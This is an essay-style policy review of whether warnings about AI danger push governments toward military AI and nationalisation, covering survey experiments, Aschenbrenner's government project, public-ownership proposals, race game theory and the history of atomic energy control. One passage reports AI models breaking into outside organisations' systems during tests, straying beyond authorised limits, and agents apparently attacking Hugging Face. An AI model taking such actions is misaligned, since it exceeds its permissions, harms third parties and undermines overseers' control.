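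In *When stigmatization does not work*, Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) blame "over-securitisation" for weakening the campaign against autonomous weapons. The campaign needed a simple, frightening definition, and the film *The Terminator* supplied one. Real weapons are harder to classify. A Patriot missile battery can fire without a human command, but it follows a fixed script and aims at missiles and aircraft. Israel's Harpy drone can search for hours and then attack, but its targets are radars. Solovyeva and Hynek want to reserve the term "autonomous weapon" for a system that assesses the situation itself, selects a human target and attacks. In their view, science-fiction imagery blurred these differences and made it easy for opponents to dismiss the whole campaign.

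They contrast the failed campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, which relied on strong stigma and won treaties in less than a decade. The difference may be due to the complexity of autonomous weapons or to their usefulness, since the great powers probably expect much more from them than they ever did from blinding lasers. With only one failure and three successes to compare, we can't tell which explanation is right. The failure does show that alarm can persuade a large audience but not the governments whose agreement matters. It doesn't show that the campaign encouraged anyone to build the weapons, which armed forces had their own reasons to want.

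### Experiments and surveys

An experiment can give a warning to some people and not to others, and then compare their answers. The closest one to the question here is now old. In June 2018 Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov. Everyone in the experiment first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people read nothing more. The rest read one of three short news articles:

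- A nationalist article quoted a senior National Security Council official and said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- An article on the risks of an arms race quoted Elon Musk and said that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilisation.

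Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and the second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages.

Only the Musk article had a clear effect, and it made people less willing to invest in military AI. Zhang and Dafoe's chapter on this experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Center for the Governance of AI), puts the fall at 27%, but the summary of their full report calls it slight, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Neither the nationalist article nor the one on common humanity changed people's preferences. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both statements, and the correlation between their answers was close to zero (−0.05), so many of them saw no conflict between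 arming against China and cooperating with it.

These results don't support the idea that warnings make the public want military AI, but the evidence is weak. The Musk and Hawking articles both warned of catastrophic war and only one had an effect, so the speaker, the wording or chance may have mattered more than the warning. Even the people who read no article had heard about an arms race, so there was no comparison group that hadn't. The groups were also small, with about 500 people in each if Zhang and Dafoe divided their respondents evenly. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, a comparison between two groups of that size would miss a real shift of five percentage points about two times in three.

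The danger in all of these articles was war between states, not an AI system that nobody can stop. No experiment seems to have tested whether warning people of extinction through loss of control makes them more willing to accept military spending on AI or state ownership of AI companies. One may well exist, because the research is scattered across several disciplines, but those who claim that such warnings prepare the public for nationalisation do not commonly cite experimental evidence.

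There is better evidence that a rival changes people's minds. Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about AI weapons in spring 2025. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% supported developing them and 48% opposed it, but support rose to 53% if another country was believed to be working on them. Unless Gallup randomly assigned each person only one of the two questions, some of the 14-point rise may come from people adjusting their first answer after hearing the second question. Still, the rise is large, and the second question differed only in mentioning a competitor.

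The finding that best fits the critics' fears comes from a survey without an experiment. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support, although the researchers had predicted less support. The difference between the bottom and top of the scale is therefore about 0.6 points, against 2.7 for perceived benefits, which had by far the strongest association with support.

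Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may fear AI because it is powerful, expect other countries to use it, and conclude that their own army needs it too. This reasoning would follow the securitisation sequence on a small scale. They also suggest that a high risk score may only mean that someone thinks AI is important, and they acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations with their survey. Their risk scale combines existential threats with unemployment, voter manipulation and loss of control over people's lives.

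A simpler explanation is that some respondents choose high numbers whatever the question. Jungherr and colleagues had also expected people with more confidence in international rules to support military AI less, but they supported it more, by the same 0.10 points. A general tendency to agree would help explain both unexpected results.

Fear of AI is also associated with support for safety rules. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. Their preferences for government over companies and for international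 over national rules were about a quarter as large. Respondents who thought AI riskier had a stronger preference for safety.

Lundgren and Tallberg varied the proposals but not the warnings, so their experiment shows what people want from regulation but not whether alarm made them want it. Government authority in their proposals meant oversight, which gives a government much less control than ownership. Together with Jungherr and colleagues' survey, their results suggest that people who fear AI can want both stricter safety rules and slightly more military AI. Politicians could probably find support for either among a frightened public.

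Officials may not think like the public. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less than others about putting safety ahead of innovation and had a stronger preference for government authority over companies. Senior officials mostly come from that group. Respondents generally preferred international rules, but those in the two countries whose governments matter most here did not. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents favoured national rules.

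### Capability, rivalry, party and mandate

A government that starts a military AI programme after hearing warnings about AI danger may have done so for other reasons. The most obvious is that it wants what the models can do. A model that can break into computer networks will alarm safety researchers and attract intelligence agencies at about the same time.

Rivalry with China similarly gives officials a reason to want military AI, and anyone seeking their attention a reason to mention national security. Pew Research Center (2026) quotes Trump saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and notes that Biden also stressed keeping AI technology from adversaries who might use it for cyberattacks or military purposes.

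The party in power may affect both the language and the policy. Most of the threat-based government texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined date from Trump's first term, and risk-based ones were more common under Biden. They consider this inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies was closer to the risk-based pattern. Voters also differ by party. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats said it was important for the country to be the leader in AI.

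An agency's mandate may affect its response to AI more than the president's party does. In 2024, while Biden was in office, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Congress had set up the commission to study the security implications of the relationship with China, so its members were always likely to see AI as part of a contest with China. Their recommendation is weak evidence of how officials with a different job would respond to the same facts.

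A better survey experiment could separate some of these influences. Researchers could vary whether people read about extinction, an arms race or ordinary product risks, and separately vary whether the text mentions China and how capable it makes AI seem. A control group would read nothing, and everyone would answer the same questions about safety rules, military budgets, state ownership and an international agreement. If extinction warnings raised support for military budgets only when the text mentioned China, their effect would depend largely on rivalry. With about 1,600 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift. Legislators and officials would be much better respondents than the general public, but few of them would take part, so an experiment on them could detect only large effects.

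Studying governments themselves requires a comparison over time. A researcher could track the budgets, contracts and legal powers of one agency whose mandate stays roughly the same. Changes after a prominent warning, such as the extinction statement of May 2023, could then be compared with changes after a major new model or a Chinese advance. Name changes, such as those of the American and British AI safety institutes, are weak evidence because they are easy to make. Comparing countries would also help, since every government heard the same warnings in 2023 but few see themselves as China's rival in frontier AI.

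Timing alone would often fail to show whether a warning led to a policy, because new models, new warnings and news about China tend to arrive within weeks of one another. The most useful evidence would be the memos and early drafts in which officials explained to each other why they needed a new power. If they had already decided to ask for it and added the scientists' warning to a later draft, the warning helped them argue for the policy but did not prompt it. Governments usually withhold such papers for decades, especially when they concern national security.

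## Why do some people expect government control to make AI safer?

People who want government control for the sake of safety usually argue that private companies can't protect model weights from foreign spies, can't slow down while their competitors keep going, and shouldn't hold so much power without answering to the public. Some add that a government could build a lead over rival countries and use part of that lead for safety work. This last argument is harder to defend than the complaints about companies because it depends on what other countries do.

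### Aschenbrenner's government project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expected a frightening demonstration to prompt it, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity. The researchers might never become government employees. He compared the likely arrangement, a form of soft nationalisation, to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

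Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough to justify a government project. He argues that probably no private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a model's weights if it made the theft its top priority. Protecting the weights would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of staff, offices built for classified work, and physical defence of the data centres. Theft would also undo a company's other precautions, because whoever had the weights could run the model without those precautions.

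A government could make theft harder, but it would inherit some of the companies' weaknesses. *America's Superintelligence Project* points out that most fabrication and packaging of AI chips takes place in Taiwan, and that moving supply chains to the United States would take years. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. They also warn that harsh security could put off talented researchers, and that gathering the work in one place would give an enemy a single target. Much of the protection Aschenbrenner wants doesn't require a merger, since governments already vet the staff of private defence contractors and share intelligence with them.

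He argues that competition prevents a laboratory from safely slowing down alone. Suppose its tests give ambiguous results and it delays the next training run by three months. A less careful competitor may overtake it, in which case the delay wouldn't make the public much safer. If all the laboratories belonged to one project, its managers could delay without losing ground to a domestic competitor.

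A rule that made every company stop at once would have the same effect. Aschenbrenner thinks regulators would be too slow for a period when the situation changed every week and nobody fully understood the problems. He may be right about the speed, but he doesn't discuss a drawback of merging the laboratories. Today a researcher at one company can examine a competitor's published claims and dispute them, but after a merger few people outside the project would know enough to do that.

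He also wants superintelligence to be under a lawful chain of command. If it is a powerful weapon, he argues, an elected government should control it, just as it controls the armed forces. He fears that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He argues that courts, legislatures and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained armies for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed at their first test.

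Katzke and Futerman reply that the few officials in charge of such a system would have the same power over everyone else, which would make a coup more likely. One of Aschenbrenner's footnotes supports their argument. He says a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need the laboratory's employees to cooperate, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. A president with the same system might not need soldiers to cooperate either, in which case officers couldn't stop an illegal order by refusing to carry it out. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI would have to put constitutional or moral principles above its operators' instructions. A rushed, secret project would be a bad place to work out how to make it do that. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, but this wouldn't give Congress a say in what they order.

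Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy, and treats its competence as perhaps the most important open question. His main claim is that a government project is coming whether or not anyone likes it. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that no such project had come by May 2026, with no merger of laboratories, no trillions from Congress and no use of the Defense Production Act for this purpose. Some of Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028, so he could still be right.

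### Private laboratories in 2026

Aschenbrenner asks readers to compare the government project he proposes with what start-ups would actually do, and events at AI companies in 2026 gave his argument some support. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. OpenAI paused some of its training more than once while it strengthened its controls. It also reportedly shelved a planned release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

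These incidents support the claim that private laboratories struggle to contain their own systems. The pauses and the shelved release count against the stronger claim that commercial pressure always overrides caution. But OpenAI decided when to pause and on what conditions to resume, and no independent body was responsible for judging whether it had waited long enough.

It is less clear that a government project would have avoided the incidents. Such a project would have needed to run similar tests, probably with many of the same engineers. It might also have told the public less. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI later worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had belonged to a classified project, officials would have had a reason to keep the explanation secret.

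### Public ownership

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that a government project might have been a better way to build advanced AI. Others want public ownership for reasons that have little to do with defence. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out that the founders of both companies feared the effects of unrestrained corporate development and promised to put humanity first. Schneier and Sanders think market incentives then turned both into the kind of company their founders had warned about.

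The proposal depends on the AI companies failing. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only slightly worse. If investors decided that the business could never be profitable, the government would take over OpenAI and Anthropic and split each in two, separating model development from the data centres. Public laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models. The data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, often under local or regional ownership, with regulated charges.

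Schneier and Sanders expect a public owner to drop the goal of replacing people with artificial general intelligence and concentrate on making AI useful. It could also limit training according to costs and public benefits, instead of matching each competitor's latest model. Both changes could reduce the danger. But a national laboratory may not have a civilian purpose. Los Alamos, for example, designs nuclear weapons. Schneier and Sanders would also cut the highest salaries to civil service levels and let dissatisfied researchers leave, so the laboratories could lose the people best able to find dangerous faults.

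Their plan is hard to combine with Aschenbrenner's, because they want open and transparent models while he wants the weights under guard. The main reason for a secret national project depends on his being right about the danger, and if he is right, publishing the most capable models would be reckless. People can therefore agree that the state should take charge of AI while wanting nearly opposite things from it.

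In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the national security journalist Ackerman (2026) wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without compensation. He doesn't want to wait until investors reject the companies, and by the autumn of 2026 they had not rejected either one. He considers seizure a question of sovereignty, because a few rich owners control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years above 10% and still works there.

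Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted. By his account, regulators could block a model's release only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than about $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. His better point is that a company is helping to decide how dangerous its products must be before the state may stop them.

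The legal route Ackerman proposes is doubtful, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. The Defense Production Act is also a strange tool for him to choose. He objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, and seizing them under a national defence law would probably bring them closer to it.

### An objection to every form of state control

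Adam Thierer of R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, opposes any government stake in AI companies, from a minority share to outright ownership. He argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and designs to support, and that companies would compete to please officials instead of customers. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter asked to fix the board, concluded that it was so committed to protecting existing airlines that only abolishing it would help passengers.

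Thierer is also worried about free speech. The Trump administration has used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with similar influence over an AI company could pressure it over its models' answers about politics.

One reply is that competition doesn't protect people who aren't customers. A laboratory that skips an expensive test keeps the savings, while everyone shares the risk. Thierer would allow "generally applicable regulations", which could correct this, but he also lists licensing and extensive reviews among the harms of nationalisation. Without either, it is hard to see how the government would stop a dangerous model before release. His airline example suggests a compromise. Congress abolished the board that set fares, but the Federal Aviation Administration went on certifying that aircraft were safe.

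Aschenbrenner would add that the open market Thierer wants to protect is disappearing, because he expected the cost of computing to leave only two or three leading developers. This partly answers the objection about competition, but not the one about speech. Owning the developer would give officials a way to influence a model's political answers, which they don't need to do to prevent a catastrophe. A regulator that could block a release but not control those answers would be safer in this respect.

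### National measures that protect other countries

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a government acting only for its own security can still protect people elsewhere, an effect they call positive linkage. For example, a government that fears terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and tighten the screening of orders for DNA that could be used to make a pathogen. Preventing an epidemic at home would also protect people abroad. Protecting model weights from a rival is another example.

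Sears identified the problem that states rarely act for humanity. Positive linkage offers a way around this, because states may not need to act for humanity if the danger threatens each of them separately. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think it is easier for a government to use its own agencies first and negotiate with other governments afterwards. All governments also have some interest in keeping very destructive weapons away from private groups.

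Positive linkage works best when the danger comes from terrorists, criminals or the AI system itself. If officials care most about defeating a rival, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect them to militarise the technology and take more risks to develop it quickly. The benefit would also shrink if a government removed dangerous biological knowledge from public models but kept it for its own laboratories, because other governments would question its motives. None of these examples requires nationalisation, because a government can order companies to add safeguards or protect their model weights without owning the companies. Positive linkage is therefore a better argument for security rules than for a state project.

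### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner hopes that the United States could use a lead of one or two years to spend an extra six months on alignment research. For that to happen, the country has to get ahead, know that it is ahead, and then choose to slow down.

Governments may find it hard to know who is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that they can't count AI capability as they count aircraft or missiles, and that existing measurements are imprecise. Two governments could both believe they were ahead, or both believe they were behind. A government with a one-year lead might see evidence of only a three-month lead and keep hurrying.

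Katzke and Futerman argue that the lead would not be safe even if it were real. If spies can steal the project's work, the rival keeps up and the lead disappears. If they can't, the rival has a reason to attack before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean. In that case it isn't racing, and the United States has no race to win.
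- The project might stay secret. This is unlikely, because outsiders could notice its construction sites, electricity use and supply chains, and the movements of its researchers.
- The rival might hold back from attacking because it expects to win the race itself. That requires a close race, which leaves no time to spare for safety.

They also argue that AI is most likely to give one country a decisive advantage if it improves very suddenly, because if it improved gradually, rivals would see the advantage coming and either catch up or interfere. But sudden improvement would also leave researchers the least time to check that their methods of control still work. The extra six months that Aschenbrenner wants would therefore come when six months would help least.

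The choice between theft and attack is a little less stark than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Spies might steal enough to shorten the lead without ending it, and a rival might fear retaliation more than the AI. Katzke and Futerman recognise that provoking a full nuclear response would be as bad for the attacker as letting the project succeed, so their argument depends on the attacker believing that a limited strike would stay limited. That is possible, especially if the attack is on computers, but a cautious leader might not rely on it.

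In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect countries to sabotage each other's AI projects rather than go to war, and they want to base a system of deterrence on this threat. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A country that believed its rival was close to dominance would first spy on the project. It could then use hackers or insiders to quietly damage the training, openly attack the cooling or power systems, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Each government would know the other could do this, so neither would try for a monopoly.

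Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose the kind of project that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended. Satellites would easily spot a huge research compound in the desert, and many of the best researchers inside would be Chinese nationals. Burying the data centres would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones, and a rival could sabotage them during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on how such a conflict would escalate, keep large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a centre that only runs consumer services.

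Sabotage may be a less reliable deterrent than nuclear retaliation. A government can see that a missile has hit a city, but it may not recognise a dangerous training run until it is too late, or may attack a harmless one. Covert sabotage could also make a powerful model more erratic instead of disabling it. The threat is also weaker, because sabotage would mostly delay a project, whereas nuclear retaliation can destroy a country.

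Aschenbrenner's critics disagree about what should replace his plan. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities and nobody could verify a pause. Katzke and Futerman think verification would be fairly easy because superintelligence would need enormous data centres, though they admit it would be harder if training were spread over many sites. But both groups object to the lead argument mainly because a government that acts on the belief that AI will be decisive gives its rival a reason to race, steal or sabotage.

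### A game between two countries

A simple game shows how much depends on these beliefs. Suppose two governments each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. The illustrative numbers below show how good each result is for one government, and the other's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

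In this trust dilemma, let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is better when 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, which means *p* is above one half.

If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, which is always one more than the 4*p* from holding back. Each government then does better by racing even if it is certain that the other will hold back, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma and trust no longer helps. The change is gradual. At 3.5, holding back is better only if a government is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same, and at 4 it is never better, however confident the government is.

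Officials will put a high value on racing alone if they think that the winner would dominate for a long time, that their scientists could control the system, and that the rival couldn't sabotage it. They will value it less if they expect spies to steal the weights or doubt that anyone could control superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman share that doubt, and their illustrative numbers make racing alone far worse than mutual restraint. If their table is read as their text requires, the values are 10 for mutual restraint, 0 for holding back alone, 2 for racing alone and 1 for both racing, instead of 4, 0, 3 and 1. With Katzke and Futerman's values, a government would do better to hold back if the chance of its rival doing the same were greater than one in nine.

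Fear can lead to a race even if neither side wants to dominate. If officials in the original example thought losing would mean conquest, the value of holding back alone might fall from 0 to −4. They would then need to be more than five-sixths sure that the rival would hold back before doing so themselves. Presenting the rival as a threat to national survival has roughly this effect.

Warnings about loss of control can also encourage restraint. If officials believed that a race would end in disaster for both countries, they might lower the value they assign to both racing from 1 to 0. If the other numbers stayed the same, holding back would then be better whenever there was any chance that the rival would do the same. A warning about AI may therefore encourage restraint or a race, depending on whether it makes officials more afraid of the technology or of the other country.

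Even officials who take the danger to humanity seriously may decide to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control, so going ahead looks safer. Holding back would look safer if inspections could reduce the chance of China going ahead to below 10%.

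Real countries are rarely equal, unlike those in this game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a follower, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. In the model, countries are most likely to race when they are nearly level, and a pause is easier to sustain if winning matters less or losing control would do more harm. In some cases the leader pauses while the follower races, taking risks for a chance to catch up.

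That result supports half of Aschenbrenner's argument. A country with a large lead can have good reason to pause and work on safety, but a less careful rival may then be tempted to speed up. The model is more useful for showing which beliefs matter than for predicting what governments will do. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure from a wide range of expert estimates, and a real pause would probably not remove all the danger. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

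Government control could increase or reduce a rival's trust. A government that controls its laboratories can promise that they will stop and enforce that promise, which it couldn't do if it depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. But a takeover might convince the rival that the race has started, especially if soldiers and intelligence officers run the project and outsiders can't inspect it.

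## Did government control of atomic energy serve safety or weapons?

The United States has nationalised a dangerous technology before. From 1946 to 1954 the federal government owned, by law, all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) and nearly every plant able to produce it. A civilian agency ran the programme, and many of the agency's supporters had campaigned to keep the army from controlling the bomb. By 1959 the country had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. The government later fitted locks to many of them and signed treaties that limited testing.

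### The race against Germany

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years. After chemists in Germany discovered fission in December 1938, he asked other physicists to stop publishing on the subject. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a study that found this effort had limited or ambiguous success at best. He then turned to the government. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted largely by Szilard, saying that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

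Szilard and Einstein therefore named both the weapon and the enemy from the start, so officials did not have to turn a warning about humanity into one about the nation. The letter achieved little by itself. Roosevelt set up a committee whose first grant was $6,000. He approved a serious programme only on 9 October 1941, after British scientists concluded that a bomb would work and could be ready in time to affect the war. That conclusion would have interested a wartime president even if nobody had warned him about Germany.

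In June 1942 Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked Werner Heisenberg and other physicists about an atomic bomb. They expected it to take at least three or four years, too long to help Germany win the war, and the country was short of labour and materials. Speer kept the work going only as a small research programme. The Americans did not know this, and many Manhattan Project scientists believed they were racing Hitler. The US Army took over the project that summer, and in its peak year it cost about 0.4% of US gross domestic product.

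Haydn Belfield, the researcher who questioned Sears's choice of cases, uses this history to warn people who believe they are in a race for advanced AI. He argues that the scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. The project's spending would have been hard to justify in peacetime, and Soviet physicists took only four years to catch up partly because spies had given them American designs. His estimate of a decade is a guess. Britain had started its own project before the Americans did, and the Cold War would have given several governments a reason to start one. Belfield's narrower point, that accurate intelligence in 1942 would have removed the scientists' main reason for hurrying, is stronger.

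In November 1944 an American mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no significant bomb programme, but the discovery changed very little. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, heard the same from a British colleague and left that December. He is the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience, and he had to keep his reasons from his colleagues. In 1985 he recalled that some of those who stayed wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

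The United States still had to defeat Japan, but nobody seriously expected a Japanese bomb, so the danger that had justified the project was gone. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge in September 1942, he had regarded Russia as the enemy and run the project on that basis. He may have exaggerated his foresight at the height of the Cold War. If he was telling the truth, he and the scientists had been working against different rivals almost from the beginning.

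In the summer of 1945 some scientists tried to influence how the government used the bomb. The Franck Report of 11 June, written by a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, predicted an arms race if the United States attacked Japan without warning, and proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. Days later, a panel of four leading physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Szilard's petition of 17 July, with 70 signatures, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and still refused them. Groves held the petition until 1 August, and Truman probably never saw it. Scientists had been essential to starting the programme, but by then the army controlled their means of reaching the president.

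### The missile gap

Belfield's other case began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the satellite Sputnik. That November, a panel of outside experts warned President Eisenhower in the Gaither Report that the United States would soon be vulnerable. Intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles within a few years. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the air force, feared that the missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground.

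Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but he had chosen to build few of the first type. A secret American estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later wrote that the Soviet Union had deployed four missiles and the United States about 40. He wrote that the discovery "virtually demolished" his belief that the Soviet Union was pursuing world conquest.

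The Kennedy administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the discovery, far more than it needed to match the force that intelligence had found. By then, contractors, air force commanders and members of Congress all had reasons to continue the programme, and Kennedy had campaigned on closing the gap. The Soviet Union began its own large build-up a few years later, starting the race that Americans had wrongly believed was already under way.

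Belfield chose two examples of mistaken races, so they don't show how often governments make this mistake. He acknowledges that governments have also made the opposite mistake. According to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, most experts thought after Hiroshima that Stalin's physicists might need four or five years to build a bomb. They were right, yet the Soviet test of August 1949 still surprised most American intelligence and military planners. A government that wants to know whether it is in a race has to pay for good intelligence and then believe it, even when it shows that the rival has stopped.

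### Civilian control

Two months after Hiroshima, Congress received the May–Johnson bill, which addressed who should own atomic energy in peacetime. The War Department had drafted it, according to the Nuclear Museum. The bill would have created a part-time commission on which serving military officers could sit, and set severe penalties for revealing secrets. Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists opposed it and became political activists to defeat it, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman withdrew his support.

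On 20 December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill to put a full-time civilian commission in charge of atomic energy. Groves thought the bill too weak on security, according to historians at the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant in Tennessee. He also wanted the armed forces to keep the finished weapons, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Congress then tightened the bill's secrecy rules and added a committee that let the armed forces follow the commission's work and object to its decisions. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, and the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the army's laboratories and factories at the start of 1947.

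Civilian control affected who held the bombs. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that under Truman the AEC kept almost the entire stockpile, because officials feared that the armed forces might use the weapons prematurely. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the armed forces held nearly all of them, though they still needed the president's authority to use them. Civilian custody was therefore a safeguard, but a later president could remove it without changing the law, since the Act let him direct the AEC to hand weapons over.

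The Act did much less to limit how many weapons the commission built. It made civilian uses of atomic energy subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The armed forces stated how many bombs they needed, the president approved the programme, and the commission produced them. David Lilienthal, its first chairman, was known for running dams and power stations, but his job at the commission was mainly to run weapons production.

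*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites Our World in Data figures showing that the number of nuclear warheads rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 in 1959, at least a 500-fold increase in 12 years. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to figures the Defense Department later declassified. The scientists who defeated the May–Johnson bill had kept soldiers from running the programme but had not given the civilians who ran it any duty to keep it small.

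### The plan for international control

While Congress debated the McMahon bill, officials were considering whether any nation should own atomic energy. In 1944 Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating before the bomb was finished. They refused, and ordered inquiries into whether Bohr was leaking secrets. In late 1945 James Byrnes, the secretary of state, began to favour international control after he found that the bomb did not help him negotiate with the Soviet Union.

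The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, written largely by Oppenheimer and other consultants, argued that inspection alone would fail because inspectors would have to catch any country that diverted material from its own uranium mines and reactors. It therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the mines and carry out all the dangerous work itself. Any mine or plant outside the authority's control would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would have a great advantage if the agreement collapsed.

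Under the plan, countries would have run their own power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this belief was technically mistaken. Even if every government had accepted the plan, it might have spread bomb material around the world under the label of peaceful use.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations, and Baruch altered it before he did so. His plan removed the great powers' veto in atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. It also required a survey of Soviet resources at the start, while the United States still had its bombs. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* opens with his words to the UN on 14 June 1946, when he spoke in the name of humanity and told the delegates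 that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Seventeen days later the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll to test its effects on warships.

The Soviet Union answered with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The two proposals differed over who should take a risk first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets before the United States gave up its weapons, while the Soviet plan required the Americans to disarm before anyone could be sure of detecting violations. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

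Historians and analysts still disagree about why the plan failed. Kimball (2023), in *‘Oppenheimer’, the bomb, and arms control, then and now*, blames postwar policy missteps for allowing the arms race, which implies that better decisions could have prevented it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Sears blamed leaders' fear of losing an arms race.

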